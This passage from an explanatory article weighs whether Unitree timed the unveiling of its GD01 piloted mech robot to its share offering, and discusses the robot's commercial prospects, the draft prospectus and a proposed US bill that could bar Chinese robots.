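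The timing led reporters to connect the unveiling with Unitree's planned share offering. CnTechPost's *Why Unitree is selling a $574,200 Transformer-like mech* (2026) points to the offering, and The Next Web treats the company and its planned listing as a bigger story than the robot. Neither cites a document or a person at Unitree to show that the company chose the date because of the offering.

Unitree had a reason to want attention. Its revenue more than quadrupled in 2025, but growth slowed to 68% year on year in the first quarter of 2026, and profit excluding one-off items fell by 53%. In its draft prospectus, Unitree attributes the slower growth partly to fading excitement about the industry and stronger competition, and warns that weaker demand for robot rentals could push prices down. The GD01, which can punch through a wall, could revive some of that excitement.

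The coincidence in dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because Unitree presents a striking product or demonstration every month or two. Its humanoids performed martial arts on China's Spring Festival television gala in February, and one ran at a record pace in a Beijing race in April. Almost any new product in the first half of 2026 would have fallen within the application period.

第一财经 noted that Unitree released the film of its "Superman" robot in August, just before its shares began trading. Unitree had already fixed the offer price, so the film could have influenced only the later market price. The GD01 appeared three months before the offering and could have affected what investors were willing to pay for the new shares, but nobody has shown that it did. Professional investors also had the company's sales figures, which should have mattered much more to them than a robot with no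 reported revenue.

Zhao Nan, the early investor, described the GD01 to Hu as an eye-catching display of Unitree's technology. This is a broader explanation than the listing, because such a display can impress customers, job-seeking engineers and local officials as well as shareholders. Zhao stood to gain from a successful listing and had no reason to play down the robot's commercial prospects, so his description of it as a showcase, not a source of profit, carries more weight. If he is right, the GD01 had achieved most of its purpose, regardless of sales, by the time it appeared on the cover of TIME.

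Song Wei, secretary general of the Zhejiang Robot Industry Association, is more optimistic about the GD01's commercial prospects. He told Xinhua that it might develop as Unitree's robot dogs had, with a technical breakthrough first, then a product, and then a search for uses guided by customers' reactions. The robot dogs are a good precedent, since Unitree sold more than 33,000 four-legged robots from 2023 to 2025. But a laboratory can buy a robot dog for 77,000 yuan, the price of a Go2 in Shanghai University's contract, and look for uses later. The GD01 costs fifty times as much, so few customers will buy one without knowing how they will use it.

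The draft prospectus, dated 25 May, came out 13 days after the launch. Its opening pages, which include Wang's letter to investors, a glossary and the first risk warnings, don't mention the GD01. In the letter, Wang names humanoids and four-legged robots as Unitree's core products and says the company will spend the proceeds on AI models, robot bodies, new products and a factory. Development of the GD01 could fall under new products.

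The GD01's absence from these pages is only weak evidence about its importance, because the chapter on products doesn't begin until page 92 and the financial results cover 2023 to 2025, before the machine went on sale. Still, if the company expected the GD01 to become a major business, Wang's letter was an obvious place to mention it.

### Selling it in the United States

The dollar price and the English post suggest that Unitree wants foreign customers, and Wang told Xinhua that the company had developed the GD01 with global demand in mind. A bill in the United States could limit sales there. Campbell reports that on 3 June 2026 three members of Congress from both parties introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban Chinese robots that the authorities consider a national security threat. One of its sponsors, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, singled out Unitree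 and accused it of benefiting from state subsidies and threatening to bankrupt American competitors.

The GUARD Act was still a proposal when Campbell's article appeared on 23 July. It would bar the GD01 only if it became law and the authorities judged the robot or its maker to be a threat. But delivery may take many months, so an American who pays a deposit now risks a ban taking effect before the robot arrives.
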